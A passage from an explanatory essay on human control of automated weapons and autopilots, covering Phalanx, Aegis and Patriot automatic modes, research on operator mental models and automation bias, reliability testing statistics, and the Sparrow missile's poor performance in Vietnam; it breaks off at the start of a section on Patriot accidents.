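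According to Work, in the late 1950s the computers of SAGE, a continental air-defence network, combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each target. The operators then ordered the attack. Later versions could send updates directly to the weapons.

Next, the computer predicts where the weapon and target can meet. For a gun, it looks for a flight time, *t*, that satisfies this equation:

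**distance from the gun to the target after *t* seconds = average shell speed × *t***

Suppose a missile is 2,000 metres away, crossing the gun's line of fire at 250 metres per second, and the shells average 1,000 metres per second. A shell would take two seconds to reach the missile's present position, but by then the missile would have moved 500 metres. The new position is about 2,062 metres from the gun, so the shell needs slightly longer, during which the missile moves slightly farther. Repeating the calculation a few times gives a flight time of about 2.07 seconds, so the gun should point 516 metres ahead of the missile. A real system also allows for gravity, wind and the ship's motion.

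The calculation assumes that the target will keep moving as it is. If the target turns after the gun fires, the shells will miss. An interceptor missile can correct its course, so the computer's first prediction can be rougher, but the computer still has to launch the missile early enough to reach the target and late enough for the target to come within range. When several threats approach at once, the computer ranks them, usually by how soon they will arrive and what they will hit.

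At this point, the system can either recommend a shot and wait for an operator or take the shot itself, using the same calculation in both cases.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode

Automatic modes exist because some attacks leave people too little time to respond. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 30. Several missiles arriving together would be harder still for operators to handle. Patriot and Aegis entered service in the 1980s, and Work describes their automatic modes as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators.

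In these modes, the system usually classifies an object as a threat based on how it moves. The main criteria are well known, but their exact values are secret.

**Phalanx** is a ship's last defence, a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it looks for objects approaching within a set range of speeds on a path that could hit the ship. When it fires, its radar also tracks the shells, and the computer shifts the aim to bring them closer to the target. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, that Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once and can engage missiles without immediate human supervision.

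These criteria do not show whether the object is friendly. The crew therefore has to know whether friendly aircraft could fly a similar path and, if so, keep them away or take the gun out of automatic mode. The crew can also require an operator to approve each engagement, block firing in certain directions, or order the gun to hold fire. But Phalanx is effective only to about 1,500 metres, which a missile at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. An operator who has not already thought about what might go wrong is unlikely to work it out in that time.

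**Aegis** links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and it defends a much larger area. Its crew writes rules (the US Navy calls them "doctrine statements") for how the system should treat particular kinds of track. A rule might cover any unidentified object within 20 nautical miles that is heading for the ship below 500 feet and faster than 600 knots (these figures are invented). Rules can also use an object's location and its reply to an electronic identification signal, which friendly military aircraft answer with a code.

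The crew chooses how much the system does once an object fits a rule. At one setting, operators carry out each step. At another, the computer prepares the engagement but a person has to fire. At the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that fits a rule unless someone stops it. Crews can switch a rule off, veto an engagement or use a fire-inhibit switch that prevents any launch. Because the crew sets the rules for each situation, it needs to know what else might fit them, such as a fast, low-flying friendly jet returning with a broken radio.

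Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies tracks largely by speed, height and path. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while an aircraft is slower and usually flies closer to level. The computer also checks identification signals and whether an aircraft is keeping to an agreed safe corridor. A crew can allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles, which may leave only seconds to respond, and still require an operator's approval to shoot at aircraft. This arrangement works only if the computer classifies each track correctly.

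US air-defence crews have two orders for stopping. "Cease fire" means that they fire no new shots but let missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" means that they must also try to stop those missiles from reaching their targets, if the equipment allows. An operator who confuses the two could let an interceptor continue toward a friendly aircraft.

Work notes that both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. It is less certain that crews can use that control well. Watts argues that air-defence operators have changed from active controllers to passive supervisors, and that some have lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing targets, a problem that fatal accidents later exposed. Watts also cautions that outsiders can seldom verify the operator's role in a particular engagement from public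 sources.

### How much time is there to correct a mistake?

| System | Time for correction | What the human can do | What the human needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Often minutes at cruising height, but seconds near the ground | Change the setting, or disconnect and fly by hand | Which mode is active, what it will do next and what the aircraft should be doing |
| Supervised air defence | Seconds, or a minute or two at long range | Veto a shot, order hold fire or leave automatic mode | What fits the criteria, which friendly or civilian aircraft might also fit, and how to stop the system |
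| Fire-and-forget missile after launch | Usually none | Nothing | What the target is, whether the missile can reach it and what else the seeker might find, all before launch |

An autopilot is the most forgiving of the three, because a pilot who sees from the instruments that the aircraft is climbing when it should be level can disconnect the autopilot without knowing what went wrong. The pilot still has to notice the problem, which gets harder as automation frees pilots for other work. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines this difficulty for autopilots that would manoeuvre a fighter in combat while the pilot divided attention between monitoring the autopilot and other tasks.

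Auto-GCAS is an exception among aircraft systems because it acts when the pilot may be unable to correct anything. Pilots can accept this partly because an unnecessary activation usually causes only an unwanted climb lasting a few seconds. Humans can override both Auto-GCAS and Patriot, but an unnecessary Patriot shot could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, so a Patriot operator needs much stronger grounds for leaving the system in automatic mode.

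A person watches a supervised air defence system and can intervene, as with an autopilot, but in a fast attack the system is closer to a missile because the crew has to do most of its thinking before switching to automatic. That is when it sets the criteria for firing and checks who else is flying nearby. Afterwards, the crew can stop a mistaken attack only if someone recognises the wrong target within seconds, from little more than a symbol, a speed and a height on a screen.

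## What does an operator need to know about such a system?

The crew of a fire-and-forget missile has to predict what the missile will do before launching it, and the crew of an air defence system has to do the same before switching it to automatic. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) argues that being able to predict what a simple weapon will do is enough to use it responsibly, even if nobody in the crew can explain how it works. Experiments on how people learn to operate machines mostly fit this view, though knowing a few facts about the mechanism helps a lot when something breaks.

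### Wood's argument

Wood has in mind autonomous weapons that contain little or no AI. Examples include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars and jammers, munitions that find tanks by vibration, sound or radar, and close-in guns like Phalanx. The reasoning should apply even more easily to a Javelin, because a person has already chosen its target. It has three premises and a conclusion:

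1. Responsible use of a weapon requires knowing when it will work correctly and when it will not, and acting on that knowledge.
2. This knowledge is enough. The user does not also need to know why the weapon behaves as it does.
3. Training can provide this knowledge without turning users into designers, programmers or repairers.
4. Therefore, if a weapon is predictable, its users do not need to be able to explain its behaviour.

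Wood assumes that the armed force using the weapon is trying to obey the law of war. (A separate part of the paper deals with opaque AI.)

Few people would deny that users must know when their weapon works correctly, but working correctly has to mean more than working mechanically. A Javelin can be in perfect working order when it is locked onto a tractor. Users therefore also need to know what else the weapon would attack and whether any of it is nearby. For example, the crew of an anti-radiation missile may know exactly which signals it homes in on but still need to find out whether a local civilian airport has a radar that emits similar ones.

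Wood addresses part of this problem with an example from Holland Michel, who wrote a report on predictability for the UN's disarmament research institute. Nobody can say exactly what a drone sent to map a network of tunnels will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier, and that what matters is whether people can predict how the drone will respond to each thing it might find. This is a good answer to the charge that every autonomous machine is unpredictable, but such predictions help a crew only if the crew has some idea of what the weapon will find.

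Much everyday experience supports the premise about training, since most people learn to drive without learning how a gearbox works. It is less clear how accurately trained users can predict what a weapon will do. Wood points out that predictability depends on who is predicting, using a pet dog, Buddy, as an example. Wood can tell six kinds of sniffing apart and knows which one means that Buddy has found food. An animal psychologist who understood dogs in general but had never met Buddy would probably be worse at predicting Buddy's behaviour. A missile is harder to get to know than a dog because it flies only once, so gunners have to build familiarity on simulators and from other people's firings.

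### What a Javelin gunner has to know

Knowledge of behaviour has to be specific to be useful. For the Javelin, it includes at least the following:

| Topic | What the gunner needs to know | What the gunner can leave to engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The target must be at least 65 metres away in direct mode or 150 metres in top-attack mode, and no more than 2,500 metres away with the older launch unit | How the motor burns and how the software shapes the flight path |
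| What the seeker follows | Whatever the gunner has framed, if it stands out from its background in a heat picture | How the processor matches one picture with the next |
| Weather and clutter | Fog, heavy rain, dust and smoke can hide the target's heat. Around sunrise and sunset, a parked vehicle may be about as warm as the ground. Fires and other hot objects nearby can make the target harder to track | Which wavelengths the detector uses and why droplets block them |
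| Obstacles | Branches, wires or a bridge may be in the way of the climb or the dive | How the fins steer the missile |
| What else it could hit | People close to the target are in danger, and so are people standing behind the launcher | How the warhead and launch motor work |
| Failure | If the seeker will not lock, or the missile stays in the tube, the gunner follows a drill. If the missile loses the target in flight, the gunner can do nothing | Which component failed |
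| Recall | Nobody can call the missile back or redirect it | Why the designers left out a radio link |

The gunner also needs a rough idea of how often the missile hits.

A gunner can observe, look up or practise everything in the middle column, but the columns overlap. For example, the fact that the seeker follows a heat picture describes the missile's behaviour and also, roughly, its mechanism. Someone who knows this can work out things that aren't on any list, such as that a tank whose engine has been off all night may be harder to lock onto than one that has just driven up.

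### Does knowing the mechanism help people operate a machine?

Wood's most debatable premise is that operators need only know when a weapon works, not why. Armed forces already rely on people in a similar way. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes Australian military doctrine in which trust depends on competence at the assigned task, and orders set out what to achieve rather than how. A human subordinate, however, can notice that an order no longer makes sense. Wood also concedes that knowing why a weapon selects certain targets might help people learn its "dos and don'ts" faster.

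The psychologists Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested something close to this in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, using a small control panel. It had a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and the task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

Half of them learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a description and diagram of what was supposedly inside the panel. According to this story, the panel fired the phasers of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two storage units, either of which could supply the phasers. Both groups then received the same training in the procedures.

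| Result | Learned the mechanism first | Learned procedures only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three memory tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after one week | 78% | 71% |
| Used a shortcut when one was available, after one week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

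Knowing the mechanism made learning the procedures 28% faster, as Wood's concession would predict. But learning the mechanism took people 1,141 seconds on average and saved them only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so training operators would have been quicker without the explanation.

The benefit also varied widely between situations. After a week, the rote learners still got the two normal procedures right 95% and 87% of the time, not far behind the others. The gap was much larger when the secondary storage unit was broken. Everyone who knew the mechanism handled that malfunction correctly, but only 63% of the rote learners did. When the phasers had failed, both groups did badly. Most people tried the other storage unit, although the lights already showed that this could not help.

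Knowing the mechanism also misled some people. Participants were supposed to try the firing button before reporting that the panel could not work. Skipping this step accounted for 28% of the errors in the group that knew the mechanism and 5% in the rote group. Kieras and Bovair concluded that having a model of a device can make some parts of performance worse. An operator who reasons from a partly understood mechanism may confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

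In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first pass through the malfunctions, those who knew the mechanism tried an average of 9.2 control actions per malfunction, while those who didn't know it tried 23.1. The people who didn't know the mechanism mostly searched by trial and error, and some of them decided that the panel was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. But by their last pass they needed only 8.2 actions, about the same as the people who knew the mechanism. A missile crew can learn by trial and error in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage, but not with a live missile.

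### Which facts about the mechanism helped?

The description of the phasers mixed several kinds of information, which Kieras (1984) separated in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. Thirty people again had to work out how to operate the panel. Some learned which switch or button controlled which path between the components. Others learned the invented physics of the phasers, including how matter and antimatter supplied the power, but not what the controls did. A third group learned the connections without any *Star Trek* story, and a fourth learned neither.

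People who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions per situation, with or without the story, while the others needed 21.0. Those who had studied the physics did somewhat better than those who had learned nothing (17.7 actions against 24.3), but each of these groups had only five people, so the difference could easily have been chance. Kieras also wrote a computer program to check that the connections were enough. The program worked out the procedures using only the connections and some general rules about how power flows.

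The useful facts were therefore about what depended on what, not how each component worked. Kieras and Bovair had already suggested that such knowledge can be "very superficial and incomplete" and still help. They expected it to help most when people face an unfamiliar device, a fault or a new goal, or have forgotten the procedure. They saw no value in it for someone making a telephone call, because the procedure is simple.

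Later work gives another reason not to assume that more explanation is better. Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, expected explanations to help, but the people who saw only the device were the fastest and made the fewest errors.

These were small studies of people using a simple panel, with no lives at stake, so they can only suggest what to teach a missile crew. They suggest a small amendment to Wood's argument. Operators do not need the theory behind a weapon, but they do benefit from knowing which parts rely on which others. For example, Auto-GCAS relies on the mission computer, and an AMRAAM relies on the aircraft's radar on a long shot. Each fact takes a sentence to teach, and a pilot can use it to work out the consequences of a fault that no checklist covers.

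### Does it help to know about AI in general?

People may also know something about a technology but little about the particular machine in front of them, which can affect how readily they defer to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People with this bias may act on bad advice, or do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

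Reliable machines can make automation bias worse. The crew of a reliable weapon, for example, gets few reminders that the weapon can be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects this tendency. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and had five practice rounds with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with part of the picture obscured.

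In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Participants were told whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

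The figure for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was also right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The share of changes that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, is a better sign of good judgement. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

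Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Someone who can identify aircraft unaided can check the machine without knowing anything about AI.

Trained soldiers may behave differently from the general public, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for other differences.

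The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. They did not switch to the correct answer when advised to in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public, although this measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

There is only weak evidence that the cadets' classes on AI explain their results. Background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group a person belonged to. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways, and they took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but say they cannot prove it.

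Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it had not, whereas the public barely distinguished between the two. This result bears directly on Wood's argument, because the cadets could adjust how much they relied on the adviser without knowing anything about how it worked.

### When something happens that training did not foresee

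The strongest objection to Wood's argument is that training can only cover situations somebody thought of. If a weapon does something that is not on the list of limits an operator has memorised, the operator may be helpless unless they understand the mechanism and can try to reason out what is wrong. The control panel experiments give this objection some support, because people who knew the mechanism were much quicker to work out what to do about faults they had never seen.

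The usual reply is that somebody needs this knowledge, but not necessarily the operator. Engineers can study the mechanism and pass on what they learn as limits and warnings, such as the instruction to use direct mode under a bridge.

Operators also have little chance to use a deeper understanding during an attack, since a Javelin gunner cannot intervene after launch and a Phalanx crew has only seconds to act. The objection is stronger for an autopilot at cruising altitude, and for unusual conditions that a crew notices before firing.

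Operators can leave the mechanism to engineers only if the engineers discover the weapon's limits and write warnings in terms of things the operator can observe. For faults that appear only in service, the engineers depend on crews to report anything odd. A warning is of little use if it concerns a condition that nobody can see from the launcher or the cockpit. In Kieras and Bovair's panel, for example, the main storage unit had an indicator light but the secondary one did not, so operators had to infer whether the secondary unit was working.

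The crew also has to receive the warning, which has not always happened, and remember it. The rote learners in the first experiment received a procedure for every fault they would meet, about as complete as a set of warnings can be, but they still got a third of their responses wrong. Finally, someone has to revise the warnings whenever a software update changes how the weapon behaves.

Even good warnings cover only problems that someone has already found. They can still protect people from undiscovered problems if the crew treats any situation outside the known limits as a reason not to fire. A Javelin gunner who can wait for a clearer shot loses little by following this rule. But a ship under missile attack may be lost if its crew holds fire, so the crew depends much more heavily on engineers having found the problem beforehand.

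## How can testing stand in for knowing the mechanism?

A gunner who has never fired a live Javelin can still have good reason to expect one to work, because other people have tested the missile and reported the results. But a few dozen successful firings prove less than most people would guess. Much of the confidence comes from combining those results with what engineers know about the mechanism, and it may not be justified in conditions that nobody tested.

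### From the designer to the gunner

Knowledge of a weapon passes through many hands before it reaches the crew, and people can miss something at every stage.

| Stage | What people do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers work out how each part should behave in the uses they expect | Uses that nobody expected |
| Component tests | Technicians heat, freeze, shake and run each part, often thousands of times | Faults that appear only when the parts are joined |
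| Simulation | Engineers run thousands of virtual shots at different ranges, heights and targets | Anything they left out of the model |
| Live firings | A test team fires a limited number of weapons at real targets | Rare failures, and conditions that a test range cannot reproduce |
| Safety review | Reviewers examine the evidence, then approve the weapon, restrict it or send it back | Problems that fall between two reviews |
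| Manuals | Writers turn the results into limits, warnings and drills | Limits that nobody found |
| Training | Instructors practise the limits and drills with crews | Situations that the course has no time for |

(Lawyers separately review whether the law of war allows the weapon.)

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the result of such work "assurance", defined as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve what people intend without unacceptable risks, "while operating within its defined scope". The paper is about AI for the Pentagon, but the definition would also suit a torpedo.

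The stated scope of a test result matters most to an operator. The gunner receives almost none of the reasoning behind the result, just a limit to stay within, such as the Javelin's minimum range. If the missile misbehaves within its limits, someone else has to find out why, which is why Wood thinks explanations are useful mainly to designers and troubleshooters.

Reviewers can also miss risks that fall between their areas. Kapusta and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has traditionally checked performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics separately. In their example, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts and a security team approves its software, but neither checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by feeding its sensors a misleading signal.

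### What do 60 good shots prove?

Suppose a test team fires 60 missiles and all of them work. The failure rate could be zero, but a type of missile that fails once in 50 shots on average would also pass this test about 30% of the time.

If each missile fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* good shots in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how high *p* could be before such a run would be a 1-in-20 fluke. To find out, they solve this equation:

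**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

For small values of *p*, the answer is very close to a simple fraction, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3:

**p = 3/n**

After 60 test shots without a failure, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of 3/60, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the missile fails no more than about 5% of the time. If the true rate were higher, at least 19 out of 20 such 60-shot tests would include a failure. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

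Doctors have the same problem with new operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper aimed particularly at surgeons, credits the rule to Hanley, a Canadian statistician who published it in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

The team would need about 3,000 shots without a failure to show that a missile fails less than once in 1,000 shots. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005) gives the price of a Sparrow, an American radar-guided missile, as $225,700 in 1991. Each test shot destroys a missile, so at that price the missiles alone would cost about $677 million.

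The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. The Auto-GCAS tests included 1,670 faultless pull-ups. If each pull-up counts as one trial, the rule puts the system's failure rate below 0.18%, or about 1 in 560. But the tests took only 103 flights, and pull-ups on the same flight shared an aircraft, a pilot and the weather. If each flight counts as one trial, the limit is 2.9%, or about 1 in 34. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

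### How engineers fill the gap

Engineers can test parts far more often than whole missiles. Suppose a missile has ten parts that must all work, and each passes 3,000 bench tests in a row. Each part then probably fails less than 0.1% of the time, so the missile should fail less than about 1% of the time. That is a much lower limit than 60 live firings could establish. The calculation holds only if the parts work as well together as they do separately, and if flight is no harder on them than the bench tests. Engineers need to understand the mechanism to judge whether either condition is met.

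The simulation that engineers use to work out the launch envelope also extends the evidence to shots that nobody has fired. To check it, they fire a few real missiles, choosing difficult shots near the edge of the envelope, and compare each flight with the predicted one. Transmitters on board send back measurements throughout the flight, so the engineers can compare more than whether the missile hit. If a dozen flights closely match their predictions, the engineers have reason to trust the simulation for the shots in between. This inference is fairly safe for a missile that follows a fixed formula, but much less so for one whose behaviour was learned from data.

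Statisticians can combine this knowledge with the results of the firings. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend starting from an estimate based on everything already known and updating it with the test results. For example, engineers might judge that their bench tests and simulations are equivalent to 300 successful shots. After 60 successful real shots, they would have the equivalent of 360, and the limit would fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

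The figure of 300 is a judgement, and a team's pride in its missile may make that judgement too generous. But Winkler and colleagues argue that ignoring such knowledge to be cautious can backfire, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, a planner who treats the 5% limit as the expected failure rate may fire two missiles when one would be enough.

Testing gives stronger grounds for trusting an autopilot than a missile, because an autopilot survives each use. If 500 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours a year on autopilot without a dangerous failure, one year of ordinary service puts the failure rate below 6 per million hours. Pilots can also rely on the past performance of the particular unit they are using, which a missile crew can't do because its missile has never flown.

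Thousands of hours of smooth cruising still reveal little about how an autopilot behaves when a sensor fails. Regulators also want catastrophic failures of airliner systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no test programme could run the three billion hours needed to show that. Even for airliners, then, engineers have to rely partly on their knowledge of the mechanism.

### When does a good record support the next use?

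A record of past success is a good guide to the next use under four conditions:

1. The conditions of use resemble those of the tests.
2. The system has not changed.
3. People notice failures and report them.
4. No opponent has adapted.

Whether two uses are alike is partly a matter of judgement, since no two are identical. A missile that works over one desert will almost certainly work over another, but it may not work over snow. Someone who knows how the seeker works can judge much better which differences matter.

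A system can change in ways nobody intended. Seals dry out and connectors work loose, especially on a missile that flies many times under an aircraft before launch. Software updates can introduce faults along with improvements. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their checks at intervals and after significant events.

Unreported failures make a weapon look more reliable than it is. If crews notice and report only half of all failures, 60 shots with no reported failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%, twice the upper limit given by the rule of three.

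Opponents can quickly ruin a weapon's good record because, unlike the bad weather an autopilot has to handle, they study the weapon and look for its weaknesses. In 1965, North Vietnam shot down one American aircraft for every 16 surface-to-air missiles it fired. The number of missiles fired per aircraft shot down rose to about 33 in 1966, 50 in 1967 and more than 100 in 1968, partly because American aircraft had begun to carry pods that jammed the missiles' radars.

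### The Sparrow in Vietnam

The AIM-7 Sparrow was the main radar-guided missile of the F-4 Phantom, the most important American fighter of the Vietnam War. The Phantom had to keep its radar on the target until impact, so the Sparrow was not a fire-and-forget missile. But its crews depended on other people's tests, just as operators of fire-and-forget weapons do, and the tests misled them.

Early test reports predicted that 71% of Sparrow missiles would hit. CSBA, a Washington defence institute, counts 27 hits from the 340 that US crews used between 1965 and 1968, or 8%. Higby, working from slightly different records, finds 26 kills in 321 shots, also 8%.

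In July 1968 the US Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out what was wrong. The result was Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault report. Ault's team divided a Sparrow shot into steps and estimated how often each step succeeded:

| Step | Tests of new missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
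| The fighter's radar system and the missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| The missile's motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| The crew takes the shot correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| The fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Every step succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the others. (The team used its own set of combat firings, so its total is higher than 8%.)

The best-known cause is that combat did not resemble the tests. The designers had expected the missile to be used against large bombers flying straight at high altitude, but the Phantoms met small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. Crews also could not use the missile's long range. CSBA explains that pilots usually flew close enough to identify targets by sight, because most aircraft over North Vietnam were American and the electronic identification equipment was unreliable.

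The Phantom's computer still calculated the launch envelope for a bomber target, so pilots had to judge the real envelope by what Ault's team called "eyeball and intuition". When experienced fighter pilots flew mock combats over an instrumented range in California, about half of their simulated shots were outside the envelope. Many missiles missed in combat because pilots fired them outside it.

But the table shows that most of the loss occurred before any enemy was involved. The success rate fell from 57% in tests of new missiles to 23% in the fleet's firings in the United States, mainly because radars and missiles in service worked much less well than new ones. If crews had performed as well in combat as they did at home, the final rate would have risen only from 13% to about 18%. If they had performed no better but their equipment had worked like new, it would have risen to about 39%.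 This calculation is rough, because hard manoeuvring can also make a missile's guidance fail, but it agrees with the team's conclusion that poor reliability and maintenance seemed to have done more harm than design faults.

Some faults appeared only when parts that worked well enough separately were used together. Engineers had designed the Sparrow to slide off a rail, but the Phantom pushed it away from the aircraft before the motor lit. The team blamed this arrangement for most of the misfires, which spoiled a quarter of combat shots. Two Phantoms with radars on nearly the same frequency could also set off a missile's fuze too early or mislead its guidance, which a test with a single fighter would not have revealed.

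The Navy also struggled to detect what was going wrong. Naval Air Systems Command found no satisfactory programme for tracking the condition of missiles in stock, and little use of onboard transmitters to record what happened during firings. In combat, investigators could not tell whether a missile or the fighter's radar had failed, so the table gives one combined figure for both.

Ault's team wanted better range displays in the cockpit, more practice firings, and instrumented ranges where pilots could learn to recognise the envelope. Few of the proposed remedies for pilots involved teaching them electronics. War on the Rocks recounts that the report also led to the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as TOPGUN. These measures taught pilots how the missiles behaved, while the engineers worked on the mechanism.

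The Sparrow missile's hit rate improved slowly, from 11% in 1972–73, according to CSBA, to 51% for the US Air Force in the 1991 Gulf War. By then the missile had solid-state electronics instead of vacuum tubes, and radar aircraft were finding and identifying targets for the fighters. Duddy (2025), in the US Air Force history *FLASHBACK*, adds that the Sparrow's shortcomings shaped the design of its successor, the AMRAAM.

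Even the 1991 figure needs care. Higby credits the Air Force with 23 kills from the same 67 shots, or 34%. CSBA counts hits rather than kills, which may explain the difference. Navy and Marine fighters fired 21 Sparrows in the same war and scored one kill. Higby also notes that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action when a radar locked onto them. In January 1999, American fighters fired six radar-guided missiles of three types, including an AMRAAM, at two Iraqi MiG-25s, and all missed. Six shots are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reminder that hit rates depend on the crew, supporting radars and opponents as well as the missile.

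### Is accuracy enough?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a general case for relying on test results, using examples from medicine. Some medical AI systems diagnose disease very accurately, but nobody can explain how they reach a particular answer. Critics want doctors to prefer simpler systems they can understand, even if those are less accurate.

London replies that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have given patients lithium for half a century without being sure why it steadies mood. Explanations have also often been wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of how cancer spreads implied this would prevent its return, until trials showed the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development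 are never approved, although each had a plausible theory behind it.

London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than theory where people understand causes poorly. Insisting on a less accurate system because it is simpler would then be a "lethal prejudice", unless the simpler system benefited patients in some other way. But London also says that doctors should use each system only for the exact task it was tested on, and that hospitals should keep checking its accuracy.

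In one of London's examples, a computer model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate only because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. The model's record depended on that intensive care, which did not appear in its output, much as the Sparrow's record depended on targets that flew straight.

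The argument supports Wood's view that operators can rely on weapons they cannot explain, but it gives less support to relying on weapons that nobody can explain. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. A conventional missile is much more like a bridge than a drug. Drug trials can also involve thousands of patients, while a missile programme may have only a few dozen firings. With so few tests, an armed force that gave up its engineers' understanding would lose much of its reason for confidence in the missile.

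Other philosophers have replied to London that, in medicine, a less accurate system may sometimes do patients more good if doctors can interpret it, because a patient's health depends on what the doctor does with the system's answer as well as on the answer itself. On this view, always choosing the most accurate system could also be a lethal prejudice.

The crew's row in the Sparrow table gives this reply some support. Suppose one missile hits 80% of the time when used correctly, but its limits are so hard to recognise that crews use it correctly only 68% of the time. It will hit on about 54% of attempts. A second missile that hits only 70% of the time when used correctly, but that crews use correctly 90% of the time, will hit on 63%. The tests of new Sparrows could not have revealed such a difference, because the crews in those tests took the shot correctly 99% of the time. To find out which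 missile is better, a test team would need ordinary crews, worn equipment and targets that try to escape.

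## What happened when operators did not know how their system could fail?

Gaps in Sparrow crews' knowledge mostly led to missed kills. Similar gaps among operators of supervised systems have led to the deaths of soldiers, aircrew and passengers on the operators' own side. Official investigators examined several of these accidents closely enough to show which fact the operators lacked and whether they could have used it without understanding the machinery.

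Most of the facts the operators lacked could each be stated in one sentence. Some were about how the system behaves in general, such as how long a battery can run before it stops tracking. Others were about its state at the time, such as which mode it was in or whether part of it had failed. Crews depend on displays, checks and colleagues to know the system's current state, because a manual can't include it.

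| Accident | What the operators believed | What they did not know | Type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | The battery was ready to track missiles | It could not track them after about 20 hours of running | Behaviour |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The symbol on the screen was an enemy missile | A friendly aircraft coming in to land could fit the missile criteria | Behaviour |
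| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Readying the launchers was only a preparation | The batteries were in automatic mode and would fire at once | Present state |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Uncertain, but the crew never identified the stall | The aircraft had stalled, and the stall warning could fall silent during a stall | Present state and behaviour |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Something was wrong with the instruments and controls | Software was pushing the nose down and would keep doing so | Behaviour |
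| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The identification system was working | It was not | Present state |

### The Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours

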